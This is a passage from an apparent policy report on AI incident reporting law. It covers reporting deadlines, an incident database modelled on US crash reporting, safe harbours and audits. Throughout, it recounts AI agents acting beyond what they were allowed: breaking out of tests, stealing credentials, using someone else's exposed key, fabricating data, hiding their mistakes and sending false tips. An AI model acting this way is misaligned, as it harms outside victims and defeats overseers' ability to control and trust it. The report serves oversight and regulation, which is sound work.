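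The law also has to define when a company becomes aware of an incident. In the Hugging Face case, one of OpenAI's teams knew in late May about message board activity and unauthorised internet access, while the leaders who handled the July security incident had not understood either. The reporting clock would have started about seven weeks later if awareness meant the leaders' knowledge rather than the team's. Counting only leaders' knowledge would also give more time to companies whose staff are slow to pass warnings upwards. The clock should start when any employee responsible for testing, security or safety has reasonable grounds to suspect a reportable event.

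American securities law starts the reporting deadline at the latest of the possible points. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). This suits investors, who want to know whether an incident matters financially, but an agency that wants to warn other targets cannot wait for the company to make that assessment.

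Whenever a legislature starts the deadline, each report should include three dates: when the incident happened, when anyone at the company first noticed it, and when the company filed. Of these, California's form requires only the date of the incident. An official can use the filing date to calculate the total delay, but cannot tell whether the company was slow to notice the incident, which calls for better monitoring, or slow to report it, which calls for a penalty.

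### Near misses and overload

GovAI's September 2026 brief recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, plans to fix what failed, and follow-up to confirm that companies have made the changes. Alongside these duties, it proposes a pilot of safe harbours for early, candid reports. The Frontier Model Forum's objection, that broad triggers make serious cases harder to spot among trivial ones, applies mainly to the wider reporting requirement.

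The volume looks manageable for incidents alone. According to TechRadar, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October 2026, and the article's total is more than 80 with other documented instances included. About half reached somebody outside the company. The article's author sells security services and has an interest in a high count, but even 80 cases over four months is only about 20 a month, or one each working day, which a small team could read.

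Near misses could far outnumber incidents. If each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's own search flagged had counted as a near miss, the company would have sent the government more reports than any agency could review. An agency could instead ask for monthly totals by type, such as blocked attempts to reach the internet or to use credentials without permission. It would ask for a separate report only when an agent had used a new method or had come close to an outside system.

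Arnold and Llerena arrive at a similar arrangement, in which light reports can cover a wide range of events and heavier disclosures are limited to a narrow range. They would also let companies make reports anonymous and combine them, so that no company is penalized for looking for problems. Combining reports of near misses makes sense, but if the government cannot see which developer sent which totals, it cannot compare developers or notice when one stops reporting.

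Arnold and Llerena also suggest that events like the Hugging Face attack may allow for more relaxed timelines, so that the company's staff can focus on containment. That is reasonable for a full account, which OpenAI published on 26 August, 36 days after its first disclosure, but less reasonable for the first notice. By 12 July the agents had taken credentials from Hugging Face's production systems, and an organisation in that position needs to know immediately which ones to cancel. Where rapid reporting would interfere with the response, Arnold and Llerena propose sending a simple notice first.

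### OpenAI's own rules

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, addresses these questions for publication, not for notices to a government. Its trigger is broad because OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide whether to disclose it.

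Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three reporting tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. The Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). This order is backwards for reports to governments, though a developer can defend it for detailed public accounts, since complicated events take longer to explain. The EU code instead gives its shortest deadline to disruptions of critical infrastructure.

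OpenAI published six cases with the framework, and they show how much faster it would have to become to report within six business days. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered the most recent case on 9 August, 38 days before publication, another on 9 July, 69 days before, and at least two on 25 May, 114 days before. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* attributes part of the delay to how OpenAI published cases. It had often waited until it could put several into one report, or had added them to the documents that accompany new models.

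The six cases also help test the legal triggers. In one, a model found somebody else's exposed access key online, used it without authorisation while looking up earnings figures, and then invented the figures when it couldn't find them. In another, a group of agents shared files through a public file-hosting site despite instructions to use only local files. Both cases fit the definition of a control incident if the actions count as significant. In a third, a model hid its mistakes when summarising its own work. This was deception, but it fits the definition less clearly because the model may not have breached any limit on its task.

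None of the reported cases injured anyone, and a company could easily argue that none showed materially greater catastrophic risk, so California would probably have received none of them. Yet an official trying to judge whether OpenAI's models were becoming harder to supervise would learn more from these six cases than from a year without any report. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and has warned that these individual examples do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

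OpenAI acknowledges some of these limits. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A company that already publishes such cases has little to lose from a law requiring its competitors to do the same, but the request makes it harder for other developers to argue that a broader trigger is unworkable.

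### A tiered rule

A regulator could use a broad trigger and still keep its workload manageable by setting deadlines according to who might be harmed and how soon. Each deadline would run from when an incident is reasonably suspected.

| Event | First notice | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acts without permission on somebody else's system | A few sentences to the system's owner and to the authority | 24 hours |
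| A control incident confined to the developer's own systems | A short report to the authority | 72 hours |
| A near miss | Totals by type, with separate accounts of new methods | Monthly |

Incidents in the first two rows would also need a fuller report later, with updates every four weeks, as under the EU code. A developer with models in several markets would have to send similar notices to several authorities, so all of them should accept the same form.

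Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report the agents' internet access by early June, and sooner if the agents had already touched an outside system. Services Australia would have heard in August, or by 1 September at the latest. The Philadelphia police would have heard on 29 September, still 73 days after the tip, unless the required search had uncovered it first.

Some 24-hour notices would be wrong. An agent's visit to an outside website may turn out to be part of its task, or the agent may belong to another company. The law should let a developer withdraw a notice with a one-line reason, and the authority should keep withdrawn notices on file. If a developer withdraws nearly all its notices, either its monitoring is poor or it is interpreting "unauthorised" too broadly, and an official can ask the developer which it is.

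## Building a database to receive and link the reports

A notice of a few sentences is enough to warn a victim, but officials with a hundred such notices in an inbox cannot easily see whether two companies have the same fault. To spot shared faults, they need the reports in one database and one format, with identifiers that link each report to a model and to earlier reports. Governments have so far published ways to submit AI incident reports, but little about how they store or link them. The best working example is a five-year-old US database of crashes involving automated vehicles, which has well-documented flaws.

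### Where AI reports go now

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), runs California's portal. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers and members of the public can use the portal to report critical safety incidents confidentially. Large developers also use it to submit summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Cal OES says that reports must be compulsory and standardised because some developers' voluntary reporting is inconsistent and insufficient. The law requires only four items on the incident form, and none of them identifies the model. Those four are a minimum, so Cal OES could probably add a model identifier without new legislation.

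From 1 January 2027 the office must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report. According to CounselStack's copy of the law, it will contain anonymised, combined information about the incidents the office has reviewed since the previous edition. It will therefore leave out any report from the public that the office chose not to review. The first edition may be nearly empty, since officials decided that even the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold. If only one or two incidents qualify, the office will struggle to describe them without revealing the company involved. An incident that the office reviews on 2 January 2027 will first appear a year later.

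The portal could soon receive many more reports. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), Governor Newsom told state agencies in September 2026 to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The experts' November recommendations also include wider incident reporting. These changes are not yet law, but the podcast host Rob Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. There were about 20 known cases of unauthorised action by AI agents a month in 2026, so a wider reporting requirement could increase the office's reports from a handful a year to several a week.

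In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the AI Office, while makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are to report them to national authorities. The AI Act also provides for a public EU database of high-risk systems, but it does not list incidents. The public has no comparable access to the AI Office's incident reports, and cannot even see when OpenAI reported its agents' takeover of the German wiki.

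The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, and countries can adopt it while keeping their own legal definitions. A government could base its reporting form on the framework, because countries that use the same criteria can exchange records without converting them. The framework is meant to cover every kind of AI incident, from a biased benefits system to a faulty robot, so an agency supervising frontier developers would need to add fields for details such as the safeguards in place during a test.

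The AI Incident Database, a public non-profit project, gives each incident a number and attaches the news reports about it, so ten articles on one event count as one incident. The OECD runs a public monitor that gathers incidents from news coverage. Neither can contain an event that only the developer knows about, but officials can use them to look for events that a company should have reported but did not.

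### The vehicle crash order

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance or automated driving systems. Level 2 driver assistance controls steering and speed but requires an attentive driver, while automated driving systems aim to do all the driving. The order originally covered 108 companies, including carmakers, rideshare companies and software firms, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

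NHTSA already had an early warning system for vehicle defects, but it received reports only quarterly. Those reports covered deaths and injuries only if somebody had alleged a defect, and they did not show whether the car had automated features. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the agency used its existing power to require any person to file reports.

All companies use the same web form. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the form's fields include the company, the vehicle's make, model and year, the type of road, what the vehicle hit, whether police investigated, and a written account. NHTSA adds a report number, a version number and the submission date. It also generates two linking codes, one shared by all reports on the same crash and one shared by all crashes of the same vehicle.

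NHTSA amended the order for the third time in April 2025, with effect from 16 June.

| Event | Earlier deadline | Deadline since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | 1 day, with an update within 10 days | 5 days |
| Air bag deployment or, for automated driving, a vehicle towed away | 5 days | 5 days |
| Less serious crash of an automated driving system | Monthly, for every crash | Monthly, for certain crashes with property damage |
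| No crash to report | Monthly notice saying so | Nothing due |

NHTSA gave up the one-day deadline partly because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not begin its follow-up for several days. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly about the most serious crashes. A 24-hour deadline for AI incidents would likewise have little value if nobody acted on the reports quickly. The case for speed is stronger with AI, though, because a password stolen by an agent keeps working until somebody cancels it, while a crash is over by the time the company reports it.

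The amendment also reduced the time companies spend on reporting. NHTSA estimates that they now spend a combined 19,208 hours a year on the order, down from 31,319. The new total is about the working time of ten full-time staff.

The first data release, in June 2022, covered 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems and 130 involving automated driving systems. Most of the later problems with the data affect how to interpret those totals. Several companies could report the same crash, such as the car's manufacturer, the developer of the driving software and the fleet operator. NHTSA found that the duplicates added little to its investigations and sometimes confused them. Now only one company has to report, unless another has materially different information. A code links any remaining reports of the same crash, but it may be missing or inaccurate if a company omits the vehicle's identification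 number or gets it wrong.

Companies also sometimes confused the two kinds of technology. NHTSA's charts used to classify a crash by the system installed in the vehicle, but they now classify it by the system that was running when the crash began. An AI incident form needs the same distinction, because a product's usual safeguards may have been switched off at the time of the incident.

NHTSA names the companies in its public files, but a company can claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automated feature, whether the vehicle was on roads and in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the incident. Outsiders need those fields to judge whether a particular software version has a fault. NHTSA still sees all three, so the redactions limit outside scrutiny more than enforcement.

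More seriously, the order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive. The manufacturers have this information, as NHTSA acknowledged when it first released the data. Without it, a company with a large fleet looks more dangerous than one with a small fleet and the same crash rate. Companies whose cars automatically send back data also look worse, because they learn of more crashes than companies that wait for customers to complain.

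Some harms do not fit a crash form. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers, for example by blocking ambulances. A car can block an ambulance without a collision, so the crash order would miss many of these cases. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), a new California law will expand reporting from July 2028. An AI database should likewise accept reports of events outside its categories, and somebody should read those reports regularly for signs that a new category is needed.

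### One report from intake to linking

An invented case shows how an AI safety database could work. On 12 November 2026, Northgate, the developer of the Heron 4.2 model, is testing an agent on a practice copy of a county's building permit form. The agent finds the real website, logs in with a password from a public document and submits three applications. Northgate discovers this in a scheduled transcript search on 20 November and files a notice the same day.

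The form should begin with the kind of incident. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides from a workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISSI's parent body, proposes two categories. The first covers attacks on an AI system, such as stealing the model, and the second covers harm caused by an AI system's use or malfunction. The form should let a company tick both, since an outsider may attack an agent by planting instructions on a web page that cause it to damage somebody else's system.

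Northgate's case belongs to the category for misuse and malfunction. The fields below make it possible to link the report to others.

| Field | Northgate's entry | Use to an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Heron 4.2, snapshot of 30 October 2026, with file hash | Finds other incidents with this model and its scores in the regular report |
| Deployment setting | Internal test, safeguards off, internet access open by mistake | Separates test accidents from failures in customers' hands |
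| Severity | Outside system entered: yes. Password used without permission: yes. Data deleted: no. Actions concealed: no. Loss or injury: none known | Grades every company's incidents by the same rule |
| Detection method | Scheduled transcript search, eight days after the event | Separates worse behaviour from better searching |
| Exposure | 50,000 monitored agent-hours in internal tests in November | Turns a count into a rate |

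Northgate answers yes-or-no questions about severity instead of choosing a grade from one to five, and the agency can calculate the grade from the answers. If the agency later decides to give concealment more weight, it can regrade every old report, which would be impossible if it had stored only the company's own grade. NHTSA's deadlines also depend on facts, such as whether an air bag opened or an ambulance took somebody to hospital.

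Northgate can leave the exposure field blank on the first day and complete it later. The other fields should be required, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer, because optional fields tend to stay empty, as they did in the Pentagon's incident records. The form should also include the website's address and the time of the event, because a victim can supply them too.

The acknowledgement should arrive automatically, with a reference number and an instruction to keep the transcripts, logs and model version until the case closes. Northgate can give the number to the county, which can then add its own logs to the same case.

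A person then has to decide what to do with each incident report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper on carrying out California's law, lists the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. One author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic. The paper describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for future policy. Emergency agencies normally sort reports by urgency and close those that need no response. If California did only that, it would discard much of this evidence. Triage should therefore determine how quickly someone acts on a report, and the database should keep every report.

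| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The agent is still running, or a stolen password still works | Telephone the developer and the victim within an hour |
| The same method could work against other organisations | Warn them the same day |
| The report matches an open case | Send it to the analyst on that case |
| None of these | Review within a week |

Northgate has stopped its agent, but the password still works, so the duty officer calls the county. To meet the one-hour target, somebody must be available at night. Staffing a desk at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or at least four full-time people before allowing for holidays and illness. That is a lot for 20 notices a month, so a small AI office should share the duty desk of an agency that already has one, as disaster agencies usually do.

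The next day an analyst sends a standard set of follow-up questions, so that answers can be compared across reports. The questions cover how many other agents had the same access, whether any of them did something similar, which safeguard should have stopped the action, and what the company has changed. Before any incident happens, companies should register a named contact who can answer these questions. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded OpenAI's statement that it had response leads and staff on call, but found no information about a serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind.

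The analyst also looks for related records. In the invented case, the county had complained through the public form on 14 November about three strange applications from an unknown sender. The website address and date match Northgate's report, so the analyst gives both reports the same incident number. A link like this would have helped with the real visa applications, where commentators still have to infer that Anthropic and the State Department were describing the same event.

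Related incidents may also have different victims and come from different companies. OpenAI has disclosed a case in which a model found somebody else's exposed access key online and used it. If analysts tag both cases as the use of exposed credentials, a search for that tag will show that models from two developers have done this. The common cause would then be more likely to be how developers train or test agents than a mistake at one company. Analysts should assign these tags themselves, because companies will describe similar behaviour in different words.

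### Counts, rates and exposure

The *exposure measure* is the amount of activity behind a count of incidents, such as miles driven or agent-hours run. Suppose company A reports 30 incidents in a quarter and company B reports five. A's agents ran for 3 million monitored hours and B's for 0.2 million:

- Company A = 30 ÷ 3 million = 10 per million agent-hours
- Company B = 5 ÷ 0.2 million = 25 per million agent-hours

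Company B has one-sixth as many incidents as the other company but two and a half times the rate. The gap is not conclusive because B had only five incidents. If the two companies' agents were equally likely to misbehave in any given hour, B would still have at least five of the 35 incidents about 6.5% of the time by chance. An official has good reason to ask B questions, but would be unwise to announce that its agents are more dangerous.

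The result also depends on how well each company detects incidents. If A's monitoring catches a third of its incidents and B's catches nine in ten, A's true rate is 30 per million and B's is about 28, so A is slightly worse. Companies can estimate these shares by planting known examples of misbehaviour in their logs and counting how many the monitor finds. Planted examples may be easier to spot than real ones, so the estimate is likely to be too high.

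The term "agent-hour" also needs a definition. If one agent starts nine others and all ten work for the same hour, the total should be ten agent-hours. Faster models complicate the measure, because a new version that finishes the same tasks in half the time with the same number of incidents would have double the incident rate per hour but the same rate per task. Companies should therefore report the number of tasks as well, and analysts should distrust any trend that appears in only one of the two rates.

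Developers should send these totals every month for each model and setting, even when they have no incidents to report. NHTSA stopped requiring monthly notices from companies with no crashes to save them time, which may be sensible for car crashes. For AI, the same change would leave out the companies that matter most to a comparison. If company C has no incidents in 1 million monitored hours, its true rate is probably below 3 per million. If company D sends no report, its agents may be safe, or nobody may be monitoring them.

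Analysts also have to allow for late discoveries. A table printed in the spring of 2026 would have missed the January break-in that Anthropic found only later. For this reason, recent months will nearly always look better than older ones. A fair comparison between quarters counts only incidents that companies found within the same fixed time, such as 90 days after the event. Later discoveries should appear in a separate column.

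Changes to the rules create a similar break. NHTSA keeps its data from before June 2025 in a separate archive, partly because the required fields changed. It also stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, so a drop in those reports does not necessarily mean that fewer crashes happened. An AI agency that changes its reporting trigger should apply both the old and new definitions for at least two quarters.

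### Who may read the store

An incident database would attract thieves because its reports would describe how agents escaped sealed systems, weaknesses that victims may not have fixed, and models that competitors don't know about.

Under California's law, staff may read reports on internal use only if they have a specific need to know. These reports and incident reports are both exempt from the state's public records law. The office or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The need-to-know rule does not expressly cover incident reports, but the office would do well to apply the rule to them too, since a detailed account of how an agent escaped can be just as sensitive.

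Transcripts are especially difficult to handle because investigators need the prompts, outputs and records of the tools an agent used, but these can contain customers' private information. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 raised this conflict, according to MeriTalk. NIST plans to examine logging and information sharing as part of its work on incident response, but has set no deadlines.

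The agency could reduce the danger by leaving most of the raw material with the developer. Northgate could send the agency a hash of each transcript and keep the transcript itself. If the agency later asks for a copy, it can recalculate the hash to see whether Northgate has altered the transcript since filing. Thieves who broke into the agency's store would get the hashes, which reveal almost nothing. The agency would have to trust the company not to lose the files, so it should take its own copies in serious cases.

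The database needs several levels of access. The duty officer needs contact details and the facts of the incident but rarely the transcripts. Analysts on a case need the transcripts for that case. Researchers could get the coded fields without names, and the public could get monthly totals. The system should also record who opened each report, because a company that suspects its secrets have leaked will want to know who could have read them.

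Using AI models to sort the reports would save agencies a lot of time when there are a few hundred pages of transcript to read. The model should not come from the company that filed the report. Transcripts can also contain planted instructions, which might lead the model to mark a serious case as trivial. A person should therefore make the triage decision, and the model should have access only to the case it is sorting.

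### Returning lessons to industry

Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers send safety information to government and to one another, and that independent experts in universities and civil society receive the most important parts. Each group can then decide what to change. If the database only collected reports and did not share them, other developers could repeat Northgate's mistake.

The agency could model its alerts on the Pentagon's alerts about defective parts, which identify the part so that other users can check for it. After Northgate's report, it could tell every frontier developer, without naming Northgate or the county, that an agent had logged in to a real website with a password from a public document. It would ask each company to search its transcripts since 1 September for logins to addresses outside its tests and to reply within two weeks with the number found and the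 number of agent-hours searched. The replies would show whether the problem was common and include the agent-hours needed to calculate a rate.

The Frontier Model Forum could carry some of these warnings, since engineers may describe a fault more frankly to engineers at another company than to an official. However, the Forum shares information only among its members, which do not include xAI or any Chinese developer. An agency should therefore send its alerts directly to all developers and treat the Forum as a place to discuss fixes.

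According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to set up a second venue, a community of interest where organisations can exchange lessons from incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, reports that more than 400 people from government, industry and universities took part in the May workshop, and lists incident information sharing as an area for future work. The community could test a draft form on real cases before an agency makes it compulsory, but it would be too slow and too open for warnings about a weakness that attackers could still use.

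Companies that operate AI agents for customers need some of the same information, as do the owners of websites that agents visit by mistake. A county that learns that agents try passwords found in public documents can remove the document containing its password and change the password in an afternoon. NHTSA releases its crash files monthly for anyone to download. An AI agency could also publish monthly, describing the type of event, the setting and the method in general terms, and withholding details until the affected organisations have made repairs. California's first annual report will reach the legislature in January, but the law does not prevent the office from issuing warnings before then.

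## Getting complete and truthful reports

An agency can pass on only the incidents it hears about, and in 2026 it would often have heard about them late. CNA noted in November that OpenAI and other developers had disclosed their agents' break-outs weeks or months afterward, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Governments can protect companies that report incidents and check on companies that might not report them. They need to do both, because protection gives a company little reason to report an incident it expects nobody to discover.

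### Why companies report late or little

Some reports are late because the company doesn't yet know about the event. Anthropic could not have told the Philadelphia police about the false tip before discovering it, even if it had been promised leniency. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about events they know of.

Liability is the most obvious reason a developer might withhold facts from a report. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. Those facts help other developers prevent the next incident, but they could help a plaintiff or a prosecutor just as much. The Super Intelligence Force increased this risk in October, when its statement on incidents also told developers to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, according to *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał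 fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a report by the Polish broadcaster RMF24.

Developers also withhold information to protect trade secrets. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI let the investigators publicly quote only 30 passages of its agents' raw reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. Competition and share prices discourage candour too. A developer that discloses an incident looks worse than a rival that stays silent, and Anthropic disclosed its models' visa applications in the same month that it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

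A company that weighed only money would stay silent whenever

chance of being found out × penalty for hiding the event < cost of reporting it.

Suppose a report would cost a developer $5 million in legal fees, claims and lost sales. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so silence would be cheaper even if the state were certain to find out. The EU's maximum for a developer with $20 billion in turnover is $600 million, so reporting would be cheaper once the chance of discovery passed 5 ÷ 600, or about 0.8%. Few companies would behave exactly like this, because they also care about their reputation and about obeying the law. But the example shows why California cannot rely on its fines alone.

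### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run the scheme with FAA money as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports. NASA removes the names and sends each person a dated slip as proof of filing.

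If the FAA later pursues the same violation, it can still record a finding against the pilot, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not show that the pilot is unfit to fly. The pilot must also have had no other violation in the past five years and must have filed the report within ten days of the event or of learning about it.

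The system receives roughly 100,000 reports in a normal year and has received more than two million since it began. When NASA's analysts see a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. They don't verify the reports, and once they have removed the names, they cannot ask the reporters further questions. NASA also warns against using the reports to measure how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file. A pilot who has probably broken a rule has more reason to file than one who found a chart confusing.

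Removing names from reports protects a pilot among hundreds of thousands, but it would do little for one of a handful of frontier AI developers. A report that agents had exchanged messages through an internal software store would have identified OpenAI even without its name. The recipients are also less neutral than NASA, since CAISI and the NSA belong to departments that restricted Anthropic's products in 2026. For developers to be as frank as pilots, the law would have to limit what those departments may do with a report.

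### The November advice

On 12 November the Super Intelligence Force asked agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, according to Shorouk News, which relayed Bloomberg's account. An unnamed official said that the standards agencies use to punish companies over cyber incidents may be out of date and may discourage companies from sharing important information. The Force had taken a harder line in October, when it threatened unspecified consequences and its head, Jay Clayton, said on television of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", according to MeriTalk.

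The accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News says the aim is to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller describes relief for companies hit by cyberattacks in which AI overwhelms defences that were reasonable a short time ago. CNA mentions options for letting operators of critical infrastructure come forward without fear of legal consequences. Geller's version is probably the most reliable because it quotes the advice itself. If so, the advice would protect an organisation like Hugging Face after an attack like July's, but do little for a developer in OpenAI's position.

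Relief for victims is still useful, since a company that has been attacked can report what the attacker's developer missed or concealed. But the advice does not bind any agency, and it does not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. A statute gives firmer protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies that share information about digital threats with each other and the government, but it was due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA. Even if Congress renews it, the Act is poorly suited to protecting a developer that admits its own agent broke into somebody else's server.

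### Does protection excuse negligence?

A *safe harbour* is a promise to limit or waive penalties for what a party reports in good faith. Critics object that it rewards carelessness. If one developer spends heavily to secure its test systems and another leaves them open, the second can escape punishment by reporting promptly.

Under a disclosure scheme run by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an airline avoids a fine if it reports an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation at once and agrees to a lasting fix. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 jets, then flew them for another eight days with an FAA supervisor's knowledge. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million in 2008, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. The requirement to stop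 the violation was sound, but the supervisor had not enforced it.

Defenders of safe harbours usually reply that conditions, exclusions and an expiry date can prevent this. Cases from 2026 show how such terms would work. If protection required a notice within 24 hours of discovery, Anthropic would have lost it over the Philadelphia tip, which it reported nine days after finding it, and OpenAI would have lost it over the German wiki, which it chose not to disclose. If the terms also excluded repeated failures, OpenAI's explanation that the behaviour was already familiar would have counted against it.

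A safe harbour can also leave victims' claims alone. Hugging Face could still seek from OpenAI the cost of cleaning up its systems, even if regulators had promised not to fine OpenAI. The law could keep the report itself out of such lawsuits, as American law does with the final reports of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. A bereaved family suing for damages has to prove its case from other evidence. The same rule for AI incident reports would remove one of the reasons for caution that Hoefer describes, and it would not excuse anyone from liability.

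The expiry date is useful only if officials decide in advance what would justify renewal. The share of known incidents that the developer reported before anyone else found them is a better measure than the number of reports, which will rise anyway as companies run more agents. If that share does not rise by November 2027, the relief will have achieved very little. Protection should also depend on when a company files, because otherwise a developer that discovers an old incident in the last month would not know whether it was still covered.

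But every extra condition makes the promise less attractive, and a company's lawyers will put less trust in a promise that depends on an official's later judgment of "good faith". Most of the conditions for pilots can be checked from a date or a public record, and AI agencies should write conditions that can be checked in the same way.

### Auditors

Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that California's law provides no systematic way to verify whether companies keep their commitments. Enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter federal rules, but its description of the law is accurate.

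The main federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding" and described the approach as self-policing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) identifies four layers of controls in the one-page text. Companies monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the company, and a board committee reviews the whole process.

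On 3 December the White House announced dates for these steps, according to CNA. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They committed to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day to review compliance. An auditor hired at the end of December would have a month to examine highly complex software before the committee meets, and the committee may have to judge compliance with standards the company adopted that week. The first review will probably confirm little more than that the arrangements exist. CNA reported no date for giving the government an audit report.

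California's two new laws concern the auditors. According to Random Lengths News, SB 813 covers the independent organisations that will assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates the register of auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The governor has told agencies to fast-track both laws, which would help any state that later requires audits, as Illinois will from 2028.

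An audit that checks whether a company kept its own commitments is only as demanding as those commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that a company could comply with SB 53 by declaring that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks, and could drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. An honest auditor would have to pass that company. The proposal that California set minimum standards therefore matters as much as the proposal to require independent testing.

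Auditors would also struggle to find omissions by reading transcripts at random. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 shows an event that the company should have reported:

- Chance of finding at least one in 10,000 transcripts = 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 63%
- Chance of finding at least one in 30,000 transcripts = 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 95%

Reading 30,000 transcripts at six minutes each would take 3,000 hours, more than a year and a half of one person's work. Auditing the company's search would be quicker. The auditor could use the planted examples that measure a monitor's detection rate, if they were kept secret from the staff and the auditor tracked whether anybody noticed each one, escalated it and drafted a report.

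### Employees and victims

Staff can report problems that an auditor might not think to look for. SB 53 protects employees who warn the authorities about a serious danger, but only if their work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported every month, and tell directors about the reports every quarter. An engineer who maintained the software store that OpenAI's agents used as a message board might not qualify, even though that engineer could have seen the problem first. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but mainly when they report suspected lawbreaking, and a developer that keeps quiet about an event below the state's reporting threshold may not be breaking any law.

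Congress may extend this protection to the whole country. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees some signs of veto-proof majorities for protecting AI whistleblowers and for mandatory incident reports to Congress, though he is less sure of support for these than for other measures. The November elections gave Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted in favour.

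Victims can also report incidents if they have somewhere to send the information. October's federal practices recommend that developers set up channels for outside reports, according to National Law Review. These channels help only if someone recognises that an incident has occurred, which the State Department did not do with the visa applications.

An agency that collects reports from both developers and outsiders can estimate how many incidents neither has reported, using a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose developers report 30 incidents that affected outside systems, victims and researchers report 12, and eight appear on both lists. Developers have then reported two-thirds of the incidents that outsiders reported. If they have reported the same share of all such incidents, the true total is 30 ÷ ⅔, or 45. The two lists together contain 34 different incidents, so about 11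 are unreported. The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, but conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both, which would make the true total higher than 45.

### Penalties for false statements

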